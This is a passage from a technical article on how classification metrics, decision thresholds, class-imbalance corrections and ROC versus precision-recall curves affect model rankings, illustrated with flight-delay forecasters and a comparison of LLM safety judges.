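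Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that error costs don't change the ranking either when every model flags the same number of cases. Let F be the number of cases flagged, P the number of actual positives and TP the number of true positives. If a false positive costs c and a false negative costs 1 − c, the total cost is c(F − TP) + (1 − c)(P − TP), which simplifies to cF + (1 − c)P − TP. The model with more true positives therefore has the lower total cost for any value of c. An airport with standby crew for exactly 120 flights can rank its forecasters by any of these metrics, provided each forecaster flags exactly 120 flights.

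Two models can therefore change places only if they flag different numbers of cases. When a paper reports that one model scores higher on F1 and another on accuracy, the first thing to check is how many cases each model flagged. The difference may come from where the developers set the thresholds rather than from what the models learned.

### The six forecasters in pairs

The table compares M2 with M3, M3 with M4, and so on, so that A always flags more flights than B. The cutoffs for recall (0), balanced accuracy (0.10) and accuracy (0.50) are the same in every row.

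| B to A | Additional delays found | Additional flags | m | F1 cutoff | Precision cutoff | A is higher on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2 to M3 | 20 | 35 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.80 | recall, balanced accuracy, F1, accuracy |
| M3 to M4 | 20 | 60 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.67 | recall, balanced accuracy, F1 |
| M4 to M5 | 15 | 75 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.50 | recall, balanced accuracy |
| M5 to M6 | 15 | 195 | 0.077 | 0.25 | 0.38 | recall |

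With each step to a forecaster that flags more cases, marginal precision falls and one more metric ranks the forecaster that flags fewer cases higher. As a result, each of the five metrics ranks a different forecaster first.

The rule also works for pairs that aren't neighbours. M4 finds 60 more delays than M1 with 120 more flags, so m is exactly 0.50 and their accuracies tie at 0.900. M5 finds 35 more delays than M3 with 135 more flags, so m is 0.259. That is just above the F1 cutoff of 0.250, so M5 has a slightly higher F1 (0.508 to 0.500).

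When positives are the majority, the cutoff for balanced accuracy rises above the cutoff for accuracy. In the synthetic delivery data, 57.7% of deliveries were delayed, and the random forest flagged about 35% of deliveries. Always predicting "delayed" flags the rest as well, and on the two-class question of delayed or not, these additional flags have a marginal precision of about 0.41. That is above 0.33, half of the random forest's F1, so the constant prediction has the higher F1. It is below the cutoffs for accuracy (0.5) and balanced accuracy (0.577), so the random forest scores higher on both.

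The rule also gives the β at which two models have the same F-beta. Setting m equal to TP / (F + β²P) and solving gives β² = (TP / m − F) / P. For M4 and M5 that is (60 / 0.20 − 120) / 100 = 1.8, so they tie at a β of 1.34. Repeating this for the other pairs shows which forecaster has the highest F-beta:

| β | Highest F-beta |
|---|---|
| below 0.32 | M2 |
| 0.32 to 0.77 | M3 |
| 0.77 to 1.34 | M4 |
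| 1.34 to 2.79 | M5 |
| above 2.79 | M6 |

Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?*, derive an equivalent formula. A model that beats another on both precision and recall also beats it on every F-beta score. If each model wins on one of the two metrics, they swap places at exactly one value of β. They found that changing β alone produced 44 different rankings of the 16 entries in a medical imaging challenge.

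Another comparison used 53 videos, on which about 60 methods had each tried to separate moving objects from the background, pixel by pixel. On average, precision and recall ranked 62% of the pairs of methods in the same order. For the other 38%, the order by F-score depended on β, the weight given to recall relative to precision.

One proposal is to choose the β whose ranking is halfway between the precision and recall rankings, measured by the number of swaps needed to turn one into the other. Across the videos, this β ranged from 0.29 to 22.79, and F1 ordered about 78% of the disputed pairs the same way as the halfway ranking.

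The proposal gives a neutral compromise, but the result depends on which models are compared. With M2 to M6, the halfway β is about 0.93 and M4 wins. Without M6, the halfway β drops to about 0.70 and M3 wins, although M3 and M4 have not changed. A halfway ranking may suit a competition organiser who has no particular use in mind, but an airport that knows roughly what a false alarm costs has a better basis for choosing β.

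### Why one rule covers so many metrics

The rule has a simple geometric form. In *ROC ’n’ Rule Learning*, Fürnkranz and Flach plotted each classifier as a point, with false positives on the horizontal axis and true positives on the vertical axis, and drew lines through points with equal scores. For a dataset with P positives and N negatives, lines of equal accuracy have a slope of 1, and lines of equal balanced accuracy have a slope of P / N. Lines of equal precision fan out from the origin, and lines of equal F1 fan out from a point P units to its left.

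Model A beats model B if A lies above the line through B. If the line has slope s, moving up along it adds s true positives for each additional false positive, which is a marginal precision of s / (1 + s). The cutoff is 1/2 for accuracy, where the slope is 1, and it equals the prevalence when the slope is P / N.

Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *The Optimal Ranking Tradeoffs Between Two Ranking Scores in Two-Class Classification*, place these metrics in a single family. Each has the form

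score = (a × TP + d × TN) / (a × TP + b × FP + c × FN + d × TN)

where a, b, c and d are weights for the four outcomes. Accuracy gives all four a weight of 1. Precision gives weight only to TP and FP, and recall only to TP and FN. F1 has a = 1, b = c = 1/2 and d = 0. Balanced accuracy belongs to the family when the class shares are fixed, with a and c equal to the share of negatives and b and d equal to the share of positives.

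A general cutoff follows from this form. If B's score is r, then A scores higher when

m > ((1 − r)d + rb) / ((1 − r)(a + d) + r(b + c))

Substituting the weights gives every cutoff in the first table, and others. The cutoff for specificity is 1, so a model that flags more cases can score higher only by raising fewer false alarms. The cutoff for the F1 of the negative class is one minus half of B's score, so it is never less than 1/2.

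*The Tile* (Piérard, Halin and colleagues, 2024) arranges this family of metrics on a square map. One axis sets the weight of true positives relative to true negatives, and the other the weight of false negatives relative to false positives. Anyone who can choose those two weights can find the matching metric on the map, even if it has no name.

Like the other metrics, MCC ranks two models by true positives when they flag the same number of cases. When the numbers differ, MCC, unlike the others, has no cutoff of this kind, because its lines of equal score are curved, as Fürnkranz and Flach show. The result depends on the number of additional flags as well as their precision. Suppose M3 flags more flights at a marginal precision of one third. With 3 more flags, its MCC falls slightly, from 0.477 to 0.476. With 60 more, it becomes M4 and its MCC rises to 0.492.

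### Two judges of language models

Collot and colleagues give a real case in which the metrics disagree. They compared two judges on a "golden set" of 1,000 responses with trusted labels, including 83 safety violations. Judge A found 63 of the violations with 133 false alarms, and judge B found 47 with 69 false alarms. Judge A therefore flagged 80 more responses and found 16 more violations, a marginal precision of 0.20.

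| Metric | Cutoff | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0 | **0.759** | 0.566 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.083 | **0.807** | 0.746 |
| F1 | 0.236 | 0.452 | **0.472** |
| Precision | 0.405 | 0.321 | **0.405** |
| Accuracy | 0.500 | 0.847 | **0.895** |
| Specificity | 1 | 0.855 | **0.925** |

Judge A wins on the two metrics with cutoffs below 0.20 and loses on the other four. It also loses on macro F1 (0.68 to 0.71) because judge B has the higher F1 for both classes. The rule also fits the paper's other pair of judges, whose F1 ranking depended on the choice of positive class. With the original labels, their marginal precision is 0.33, which is high enough for the judge that flags more to win on F1 and balanced accuracy, but not on accuracy or precision.

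The F1 ranking of the first pair is easily reversed. The judges have equal F-beta scores at a β of 1.20, so judge A would rank first on F2. If each judge kept its own recall and false positive rate, judge A would also have the higher F1 on any golden set with more than about 11.5% violations, and the higher accuracy above about 27%. Judge A would have the higher balanced accuracy at any prevalence.

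### Why balanced accuracy suits comparisons of prevalence

Collot and colleagues base their main argument for balanced accuracy on what judges are for. Developers use a judge to estimate how often each of several language models misbehaves, and then compare the estimates. If a model's true violation rate is x, the judge reports a rate of

y = recall × x + false positive rate × (1 − x)

If two models' true violation rates differ by Δx, the rates a judge reports differ by J × Δx, where J (Youden's J) is the judge's recall minus its false positive rate. J equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so J and balanced accuracy always rank judges in the same order. J is 0.614 for judge A and 0.491 for judge B. If one model violates the rules in 5% of its responses and another in 15%, the reported gap is 6.1 percentage points with judge A and 4.9 with judge B.

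The formula is right, but a larger gap is not always easier to detect. Judge A's additional false alarms also add random variation to its estimates. With 200 responses from each model, a normal approximation gives judge A about a 94% chance of ranking the 5% and 15% models correctly, and judge B about 93%. For models with violation rates of 1% and 3%, the chances are 63% for judge A and 64% for judge B. Judge A's clear lead in balanced accuracy gives it almost no advantage in these two comparisons.

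J also describes the differences between models' rates, not the rates themselves. For the model with a true rate of 5%, judge A reports 17.6% and judge B reports 10.0%. A developer who wants the rate itself would get a closer estimate from judge B, unless they correct for the judge's known error rates.

Collot and colleagues tested their recommendation in 100,000 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had three judges and five language models with true violation rates between 1% and 50%. They applied every judge to 200 responses per model to find which judge ordered the models best. They then checked whether each metric, computed on a separate golden set of 800 responses, would have picked that judge. The last column gives the average loss in the share of model pairs that the chosen judge ordered correctly.

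| Metric used to choose the judge | Picked the best judge | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | **75.2%** | **0.033** |
| Macro F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

The paper's appendix gives sample sizes of 2,000 and 2,000 for the same results. When the researchers varied the golden set, balanced accuracy had the smallest average loss at every prevalence they tried. The loss from using accuracy was more than twice as large on sets with 0.5% to 5% violations as on balanced sets.

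The simulation probably overstates the advantage of balanced accuracy on a realistic shortlist. It drew each judge's recall and false positive rate independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so half of the judges were worse than chance and tended to rank the models backwards. Balanced accuracy scores such judges below 0.5, but F1 may rank them above useful ones. On a golden set with 30% violations, a judge with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.95 has an F1 of 0.437, while a cautious but useful judge with a recall of 0.30 and a false positive rate of 0.05 has an F1 of 0.424. Few developers would shortlist the first judge, so a simulation restricted to judges that beat chance would better reflect the choice they face.

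The argument also assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rate on every model. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that some judges favour responses from related models, which would distort the comparison whatever metric the developer used to choose the judge.

### Why the argument does not carry over to other uses

When someone acts on each flag, false alarms and misses have their own consequences, and a judge's effect on estimated differences is irrelevant. A developer who uses a judge to block individual responses needs to know how many safe responses it will block. With 83 violations in 1,000 responses, balanced accuracy favours the judge that flags more as long as it raises fewer than about 11 additional false alarms for each additional violation it catches. That limit may be reasonable, but nobody chose it, because it is just the ratio of safe responses to violations in the golden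 set.

Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, makes this objection in medicine, where researchers often use J to set the threshold of a diagnostic test. Youden's original article described the index as treating false positives and false negatives as equally undesirable. Smits shows that this is true only when half the population has the disease. At a prevalence of 25%, J counts one missed patient as heavily as three false alarms, and at 75% the ratio is reversed. Smits finds it hard to imagine that an oncologist would judge a missed lung cancer differently in men and women just because the disease is more common in men.

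Smits accepts J in some settings. Screening a population in which a disease is rare calls for high sensitivity, because a positive result only sends someone to a doctor. Where the disease is common and a positive result leads to invasive treatment, specificity matters more. The weight J gives to missed cases relative to false alarms shifts in the right direction in both settings, so Smits objects to using J by default.

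Balanced accuracy gives false alarms less weight relative to missed delays when delays are rarer. In EUROCONTROL's figures, 28.5% of departures left more than 15 minutes late in January 2026 and 18.4% in April. An airport that compared forecasters by balanced accuracy would accept up to 2.5 more false alarms for each extra delay found in January and up to 4.4 in April, even if reassigning a gate cost the same in both months.

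## Set the threshold before comparing models

Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 can rank two models differently only if the models flag different numbers of cases, and a model's threshold determines how many it flags. The metrics use the flags, not the models' scores, so each metric evaluates a model and its threshold together. Comparing the models fairly requires setting both thresholds by the same rule first.

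### One model at five thresholds

Suppose M2 to M6 are a single model that sorts the 1,000 flights into six groups and gives every flight in a group the same probability of delay:

| Group | Flights | Late flights | Probability of delay | Result of flagging this group and those above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 20 | 0.80 | M2 |
| 2 | 35 | 20 | 0.57 | M3 |
| 3 | 60 | 20 | 0.33 | M4 |
| 4 | 75 | 15 | 0.20 | M5 |
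| 5 | 195 | 15 | 0.077 | M6 |
| 6 | 610 | 10 | 0.016 | every flight flagged |

The model reproduces M2's results at a threshold of 0.6, M3's at 0.5, M4's at 0.3, M5's at 0.15 and M6's at 0.05. An airport that compared these results under five different names would only be ranking thresholds, but it might wrongly conclude that the winner had a better algorithm or better data.

The default threshold of 0.5 can be far from the best one. In an example from the scikit-learn manual, a model for an insurance company scores highest on the chosen business metric at a threshold of about 0.02. Moving the threshold changes the predicted labels but not the probabilities.

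### The best threshold for each metric

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 30% of the flights to which it gives a 0.3 probability of delay should be late. The model in the table is calibrated by construction.

When a model is calibrated, a flight's probability of delay is also the expected marginal precision of flagging it. Each metric's cutoff for marginal precision therefore becomes a threshold:

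| Metric | Best threshold | Value for these flights | Groups flagged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1/2 | 0.500 | 1 and 2 | M3 |
| F1 | half the highest F1 the model can reach | 0.545 / 2 = 0.273 | 1 to 3 | M4 |
| Balanced accuracy | the prevalence | 0.100 | 1 to 4 | M5 |

Lipton and colleagues proved that the best threshold for a calibrated model's F1 is half the highest F1 it can reach. At that threshold, the model flags every group whose probability of delay is above half its F1 and no group whose probability is below it. F1 can't exceed 1, so the best threshold can't exceed 0.5.

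The rule can't be used to find the threshold directly, because it requires the best F1, which itself depends on the threshold. In practice, developers sort the cases by score, compute F1 at each possible threshold and keep the one with the highest F1. The rule is more useful afterwards as a check, because if the chosen threshold is far from half the F1 it produces, the scores are probably not calibrated.

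A model doesn't have to be calibrated to reach its best F1. *Optimizing F-Measures* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2012) proves that applying the right threshold to the true probabilities gives the highest possible F-beta in the whole population, and that any score that ranks the cases in the same order does equally well with the right threshold of its own. *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance* supports the same approach for balanced accuracy, showing that, under mild conditions, tuning a threshold on suitable probability estimates approaches the best possible result as the data grow.

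### When the best F1 comes from flagging everything

Suppose a model has no information about individual flights and gives each one a 0.10 probability of delay. Flagging every flight gives an F1 of 0.182. The rule for F1 sets the threshold at half of that, 0.091, which is below 0.10, so it flags every flight.

Lipton and colleagues proved that if a classifier's scores are uninformative, flagging every case maximizes F1 at any prevalence p. Flagging a random share q of cases gives an F1 of about 2pq / (p + q), which keeps rising as q increases. With the same classifier, the threshold that maximizes accuracy would flag nothing when positives are rare.

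A model that flags everything is easy to spot when there is only one label, but can go unnoticed when F1 is averaged over many. Lipton and colleagues trained a system to tag biomedical articles with 26,853 subject terms and set a threshold for each term to maximise macro F1. For "Humans", a common term, the best F1 was 0.916 and the threshold was 0.458. For "Platypus", the model had almost no useful information, and the best F1 was 0.0005. With the threshold at half that value, the system tagged 980 articles with "Platypus", more than a third of the test set.

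Whether a case is flagged can also depend on the other cases in its batch. In an example from the same paper, a case has a probability of 0.1. If that is the highest probability in the batch, flagging the case raises the expected F1. In a large batch where every other case has a probability of 0.5, flagging all the others gives an F1 of about 2/3. The threshold is then about 1/3, so the case with a probability of 0.1 is not flagged.

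An airport that retuned its threshold for F1 every day could flag a flight with a 0.3 probability of delay on a calm day and leave an equally risky flight unflagged on a stormy one. Nothing about gate staff or passengers justifies the difference. Using one threshold all year avoids this, but that threshold still depends on the mix of flights in the data used to choose it.

### How class weights and resampling change the number of flags

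Developers often respond to class imbalance by changing how they train the model. They may use class weights, which make errors on the rare class count for more, or resample the training data by discarding common cases (undersampling) or adding rare ones (oversampling). SMOTE, a popular form of oversampling, creates artificial rare cases by interpolating between a real one and one of its nearest neighbours.

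All of these methods tend to raise the scores for the rare class. In the ideal case, giving each late flight a weight of w multiplies the odds of delay by w, where the odds are the probability of delay divided by the probability of no delay. With 900 on-time flights and 100 late ones, a weight of 9 balances the classes. The six groups' scores then change as follows:

| Group | Score without weights | Score with a weight of 9 |
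|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.077 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.13 |

At the default threshold of 0.5, the unweighted model flags two groups (M3) and the weighted model flags four (M5). Recall is higher with the weights, at 0.75 instead of 0.40, and accuracy is lower, at 0.855 instead of 0.920. Both models rank the groups in the same order, and the unweighted model at a threshold of 0.1 would give exactly the same results as the weighted model at 0.5.

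Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, showed that multiplying the number or weight of the negative training cases by t / (1 − t) makes a threshold of 0.5 behave like a threshold of t. Multiplying the weight of the positive cases by (1 − t) / t has the same effect, so a weight of w on the positives makes 0.5 equivalent to an original threshold of 1 / (1 + w). With balanced weights, this original threshold equals the prevalence, which is the best threshold for balanced accuracy. For instance, Shelke and colleagues' weight of 4.23 makes 0.5 equivalent to an original threshold of 0.191, the share of late flights in their data. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and then choosing the threshold explicitly.

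*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) used logistic regression to predict whether ovarian tumours were malignant, in data where about 20% were. Without resampling, a threshold of 0.5 gave a recall of about 30% and a specificity of 96%. After undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE, the same threshold gave a recall of around 70% and a specificity of around 75%. Lowering the original model's threshold to 0.192, the prevalence in the training data, changed recall and specificity by about as much. The resampled models were no better than the original at ranking malignant tumours above benign ones, and they overestimated the odds of malignancy by a factor of roughly 3.7 to 4.5. This is close to the factor of 4.2 that the odds rule predicts, since the training data had 4.2 benign tumours for each malignant one.

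*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) compared SMOTE with no resampling on 106 datasets, using six learning methods on each. SMOTE scored higher in 83.5% of the comparisons on the geometric mean of recall and specificity and 61.8% on F1, but only 49.7% on AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. For random forests and gradient boosting, tuning the threshold without resampling beat SMOTE on the geometric mean by a median of about 0.04. Yet only three of the 71 published studies reviewed in the paper included a moved threshold among the methods they compared.

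Recalibrating a model's probabilities can lower its F1 if the threshold stays at 0.5. Liu (2026) found in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* that SMOTE raised average F1 from 0.530 to 0.546 across five datasets. Recalibrating the SMOTE models made their probabilities more accurate than those of the original models, but F1 fell to about 0.51. This drop is consistent with the half-F1 rule. A calibrated model with an F1 near 0.5 needs a threshold near 0.25 to maximize F1, so 0.5 is too high. SMOTE inflates the scores, which partly compensates for the high threshold.

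Resampling doesn't always amount to a change of threshold, though. SMOTE also changes the distribution of cases within the rare class, and Liu found that the formula for correcting class proportions did not repair its probabilities. It can improve a model too. Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, tested four types of model on 45 tasks, choosing thresholds for F1 on separate validation data. The table shows the average change in F1 compared with the same type of model trained without SMOTE and used at 0.5:

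| Model | Tuned threshold | SMOTE and tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | **+0.101** | +0.092 |
| Gradient boosting | **+0.057** | +0.036 |
| Logistic regression | **+0.044** | +0.005 |
| Neural network | +0.035 | **+0.170** |

SMOTE helped the neural network far more than tuning alone did, but it added nothing for the other three models. Thirty of the tasks used synthetic data and the other 15 came from only three sources, so the size of these gains may not carry over to flight delays. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic improvement in AUROC from any of three resampling methods across ten real clinical datasets covering more than 600,000 patients. Tuning the threshold both with and without resampling shows whether resampling helps on a particular dataset.

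### A flight-departure model at two thresholds

Zhou's model of US departures shows how much a threshold can change the results. It works in two stages. The first estimates whether a flight will absorb a delay inherited from the aircraft's previous flight, for instance through a quick turnaround. The second combines that estimate with schedule, weather and congestion data to predict whether the flight will leave more than 15 minutes late. Zhou reports results at the default threshold and at 0.625, the threshold with the highest F1:

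| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.625 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.8752 | **0.8917** |
| F1, delayed | 0.7281 | **0.7380** |
| Recall, delayed | **0.7339** | 0.6697 |
| Recall, on time | 0.9169 | **0.9572** |
| Balanced accuracy | **0.825** | 0.813 |

Rearranging the formula for F1 gives precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1), which is 0.722 at the default threshold and 0.822 at the higher one, matching the paper's table. Per 1,000 departures, of which about 228 were delayed, raising the threshold cuts flags from about 231 to 186, which removes 31 false alarms but misses 15 more delays.

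About 32% of the extra flags at the lower threshold were correct. That is below the cutoffs for accuracy (50%) and F1 (37%) but above the cutoff for balanced accuracy (23%). The higher threshold therefore gives better accuracy and F1, while the lower one gives better balanced accuracy, just as two different models can rank differently depending on the metric.

The paper's text and table disagree about accuracy at 0.5. The text gives 0.8975 and then says that accuracy "slightly improves to 0.892" at the higher threshold, which would be a fall. Recomputing accuracy from the two recalls and the 22.77% delay rate settles the matter:

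0.2277 × 0.7339 + 0.7723 × 0.9169 = 0.875

The table is right, and accuracy did rise. The text's figure is almost identical to the model's AUROC of 0.8977, which may explain the mistake. The text also reports a recall above 68% for delayed flights at a precision above 82%, but the table gives a recall of 67% at that precision.

The table also lists an AUROC of 0.8977 at the first threshold and 0.891 at the second, even though AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. The two columns may come from slightly different versions of the model, in which case the threshold isn't the only difference between them.

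The half-F1 rule would put the threshold at 0.369 if the scores were calibrated, so the actual threshold of 0.625 suggests they are not. Zhou trained the model with extra weight on delayed flights, which would push its scores up. The paper doesn't give the weight, but if it balanced the classes, a score of 0.625 would correspond to a probability of about 0.33, close to 0.369.

Zhou's methods section describes tuning the threshold for F-beta with β above 1, to favour recall, but the results use a threshold tuned for F1. Raising the threshold from the default 0.5 to the tuned 0.625 lowers recall by more than six percentage points. For any β above about 1.13, the default threshold has the higher F-beta. With β = 2, for example, it scores 0.732, compared with 0.695 for the tuned threshold.

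The threshold also affects the comparison with simpler models. Zhou reports an accuracy of 0.892 for the two-stage model and 0.869 for the best baseline, but doesn't say which thresholds the baselines used. If they used 0.5, the two-stage model's comparable accuracy is 0.875, and its lead shrinks from 2.3 percentage points to 0.7. The model also has a higher AUROC than the baselines, so it probably ranks flights better, but most of its apparent advantage in accuracy could come from tuning its threshold and not theirs.

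### Tune every model for the same objective

A fair comparison needs three separate sets of data: one to train the models, one to choose their thresholds (the validation data) and one to test the results. The procedure is then:

1. Train each model on the training data, and apply any resampling to those data only.
2. Choose one objective for all the models, such as the highest F1, a fixed number of flags or a minimum recall.
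3. Use the validation data to find the threshold that best meets the objective for each model.
4. Keep those thresholds fixed, score every model once on the test data, and report the threshold and number of flags with the results.

If an airport can respond to only 120 alerts, it should set each model's threshold to flag about 120 flights. If it must catch 75% of delays, it should set each threshold to reach that recall and compare false alarms. Either way, the metrics will rank the models in the same order. Because the thresholds are matched on the validation data, the models will still differ slightly in number of flags or recall on the test data.

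Developers who set the threshold by maximising a metric should use the metric they intend to report. Scikit-learn's threshold-tuning tool maximises balanced accuracy by default. With the six groups of flights, it would select M5's threshold, which gives an F1 of 0.508, when the same model could reach 0.545 at another threshold.

Comparing every model at a threshold of 0.5 favours some models over others. In Musayev's tests, random forests gained 0.066 more F1 from tuning the threshold than neural networks did, so a random forest could score several points below a neural network at 0.5 and above it after tuning. Calibration error did not help predict which models would gain, and Musayev recommends tuning every time.

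The default threshold of 0.5 can reverse a ranking. At 0.5, the unweighted model of the six groups has an F1 of 0.500. Suppose a slightly weaker model, trained with balanced weights, flags 195 flights at 0.5 and finds 74 delays. Its F1 is 0.502, so it appears better. If each model instead uses its best threshold for F1 and flags 120 flights, the first finds 60 delays and the weaker one finds 59. The first model then has the higher F1, at 0.545 compared with 0.536.

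Choosing thresholds or other settings on the test data creates a different bias, because developers keep whichever setting happened to suit those cases. In 35 of the 71 studies that Intharah and colleagues reviewed, researchers chose their own method's settings, or the amount of resampling, using results on the evaluation data. The bias grows with the number of settings tried. In one study, the researchers tried 294 configurations of their new method and two of SMOTE.

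A threshold chosen on validation data can also be wrong if the data contain few positive cases. Lipton and colleagues simulated a model whose scores carried no information, and chose the threshold with the best F1 on a million cases. Flagging every case gives such a model its best F1 on average. But when positives were very rare, the chosen threshold typically flagged only a small fraction of cases, because a few positives that had received high scores by chance were enough to produce the best F1. They calculate that such mistakes remain a risk until the number of cases exceeds about (1 − p) / p², where p is the prevalence. That is 90 cases when p is 0.1 but 9,900 when p is 0.01. An airport tuning a model to predict delays of more than an hour will therefore need a much larger validation set than one predicting delays of more than 15 minutes.

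## Compare models over all thresholds

A developer who does not yet know how many flights an airport will want to flag has no basis for setting a threshold. The developer can instead compare models over all thresholds, usually with the ROC curve or the precision-recall curve, or with the area under either one. The two areas can rank the same models differently, and researchers disagree about which to use when positives are rare.

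### Building the two curves

Both curves start with a threshold so high that the model flags nothing, and lower it until the model flags everything. Each threshold gives one point. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. The precision-recall curve plots precision on the vertical axis against recall on the horizontal axis. If M2 to M6 are one model at five thresholds, as in the six groups of flights, the points are:

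| | False positive rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing (M1) | 0.000 | 0.00 | undefined |
| M2 | 0.006 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| M3 | 0.022 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| M4 | 0.067 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| M5 | 0.133 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| M6 | 0.333 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Flag everything | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The ROC curve runs from the bottom left corner to the top right, and a better model's curve bends further towards the top left. A random ordering of the flights follows the diagonal on average. On the precision-recall plot, better curves stay closer to the top right, and a random ordering gives a roughly flat line at a precision equal to the prevalence.

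Once the prevalence p is known, every point on one curve except the origin of the ROC plot fixes a point on the other:

precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate)

For M4, that is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.06) = 0.50.

*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) explains that straight lines are correct between ROC points but not between precision-recall points. For example, halfway between M5 and M6, a model that flagged half of the fifth group at random would have 82.5 true positives and 210 false positives on average, a precision of 0.282. A straight line between the two points would give 0.308.

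### What each area averages

AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. The 100 late and 900 on-time flights form 90,000 pairs. The model orders 78,400 of them correctly, counting each tie as half a pair, so its AUROC is 0.871. Random ordering gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1, whatever the prevalence.

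AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is the average precision over all levels of recall. Developers usually estimate it with a sum called average precision, which multiplies the precision at each threshold by the increase in recall since the previous one. For the six groups, it is

0.20 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.67 + 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.38 + 0.15 × 0.23 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.496

*Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) uses this sum because straight lines overestimate the area. Here, straight lines would give 0.552, while the correct curves give 0.539. The three figures differ this much because the model produces only six distinct scores.

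Random orderings of the 1,000 flights would have an average precision of about 0.106, slightly above the prevalence of 0.10, because a late flight that happens to come first has a precision of 1.

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) expresses both areas as averages over the positive cases. If the score of each late flight is used in turn as the threshold, the AUROC is the average specificity at those thresholds and the AUPRC is the average precision. False alarms lower specificity by their share of all on-time flights, a fixed total, and lower precision by their share of the flights flagged. Nine false alarms therefore always lower specificity by 0.01, but they lower precision by 0.36 if the model has flagged 25 flights and by only 0.02 if it has flagged 390. As a result, AUPRC puts most of its weight on false alarms among the highest-scored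 flights.

AUROC and AUPRC can rank two models differently only if the models' ROC curves cross. If one curve lies above the other throughout, its model has a lower false positive rate at the same recall, which by the formula for precision always means higher precision. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) uses this link between false positive rate and precision to prove that the same ideal scores maximise both AUROC and AUPRC.

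### The case for AUPRC when positives are rare

Many researchers consider AUPRC the better measure when positives are rare, because a small false positive rate can still mean many false alarms. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (Altman, 2026) tested detectors for a rare heart-rhythm condition on 66,951 electrocardiograms, of which 142 showed it. With 471 negatives for each positive, a false positive rate of 1% produces 4.7 false alarms per positive case. At that rate, even a detector that found every case would have a precision of only about 0.18, although its point on the ROC plot would be almost in the top left corner.

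Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that ROC plots mislead readers in this way. In one of their examples, a classifier with recall and specificity of 0.6 has a precision of 0.6 on balanced data but 0.33 when a quarter of the cases are positive, although its ROC point is the same in both. They prefer the precision-recall plot because precision is a direct estimate of the share of future flags that will be right.

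In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) trace the claim to a passing remark in a widely cited paper by Davis and Goadrich. They reply that anyone can calculate precision from a point on the ROC curve and the prevalence, so the curve hides nothing. The curve describes how well a model separates the classes, while precision also depends on the prevalence in the population where the model is applied.

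The claim remains common. It appears in the 2026 guide *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, with the usual argument about false positive rates. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), a study of methods for predicting missing connections in networks, recommends AUPRC as the first choice.

Precision and recall depend on the threshold as well as the model, so poor values alongside a high AUROC don't necessarily show that AUROC is misleading, though they are often cited as evidence that it is. In *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, Ventura, Andrade and colleagues predicted which of 17,018 hospital patients with COVID-19 would need dialysis or similar treatment, as 9.5% did. The model's AUROC was 0.928, but at a threshold of 0.5 it flagged only about 6.6% of patients, with a precision of 0.539 and a recall of 0.372. When the researchers rebalanced the training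 data, recall rose, precision fell and AUROC barely moved, which is the pattern to expect if rebalancing mainly changed how many patients the model flagged. AUPRC would not have revealed such a change either, because it too depends only on the order of the scores.

### Which ranking mistakes each area rewards correcting

McDermott and colleagues reject the claim that class imbalance makes AUPRC the better measure. They compare AUPRC with AUROC by asking how much each rises after correcting one mistake in a model's ranking. A mistake here is a negative case ranked just above a positive one, and correcting it means swapping the two.

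Their theorem says that every such correction raises AUROC by the same amount, while AUPRC rises more for corrections near the top. With 100 late flights and 900 on-time ones, any swap puts one more of the 90,000 pairs in the right order, so AUROC rises by 1/90,000. The effect on average precision depends on the position:

- If the 20th late flight in the ranking moves from 26th place to 25th, average precision rises by (20/25 − 20/26) / 100, or 0.00031.
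- If the 90th late flight moves from 391st place to 390th, it rises by (90/390 − 90/391) / 100, or 0.000006.

The first correction counts about 52 times as much as the second. This extra weight on the top of the list exists at any prevalence, so McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice between the areas should depend on which mistakes matter to the user. They also argue that AUROC's higher values on imbalanced data are no reason to reject it, because a measure for comparing models needs to reward the right improvements, not give low numbers.

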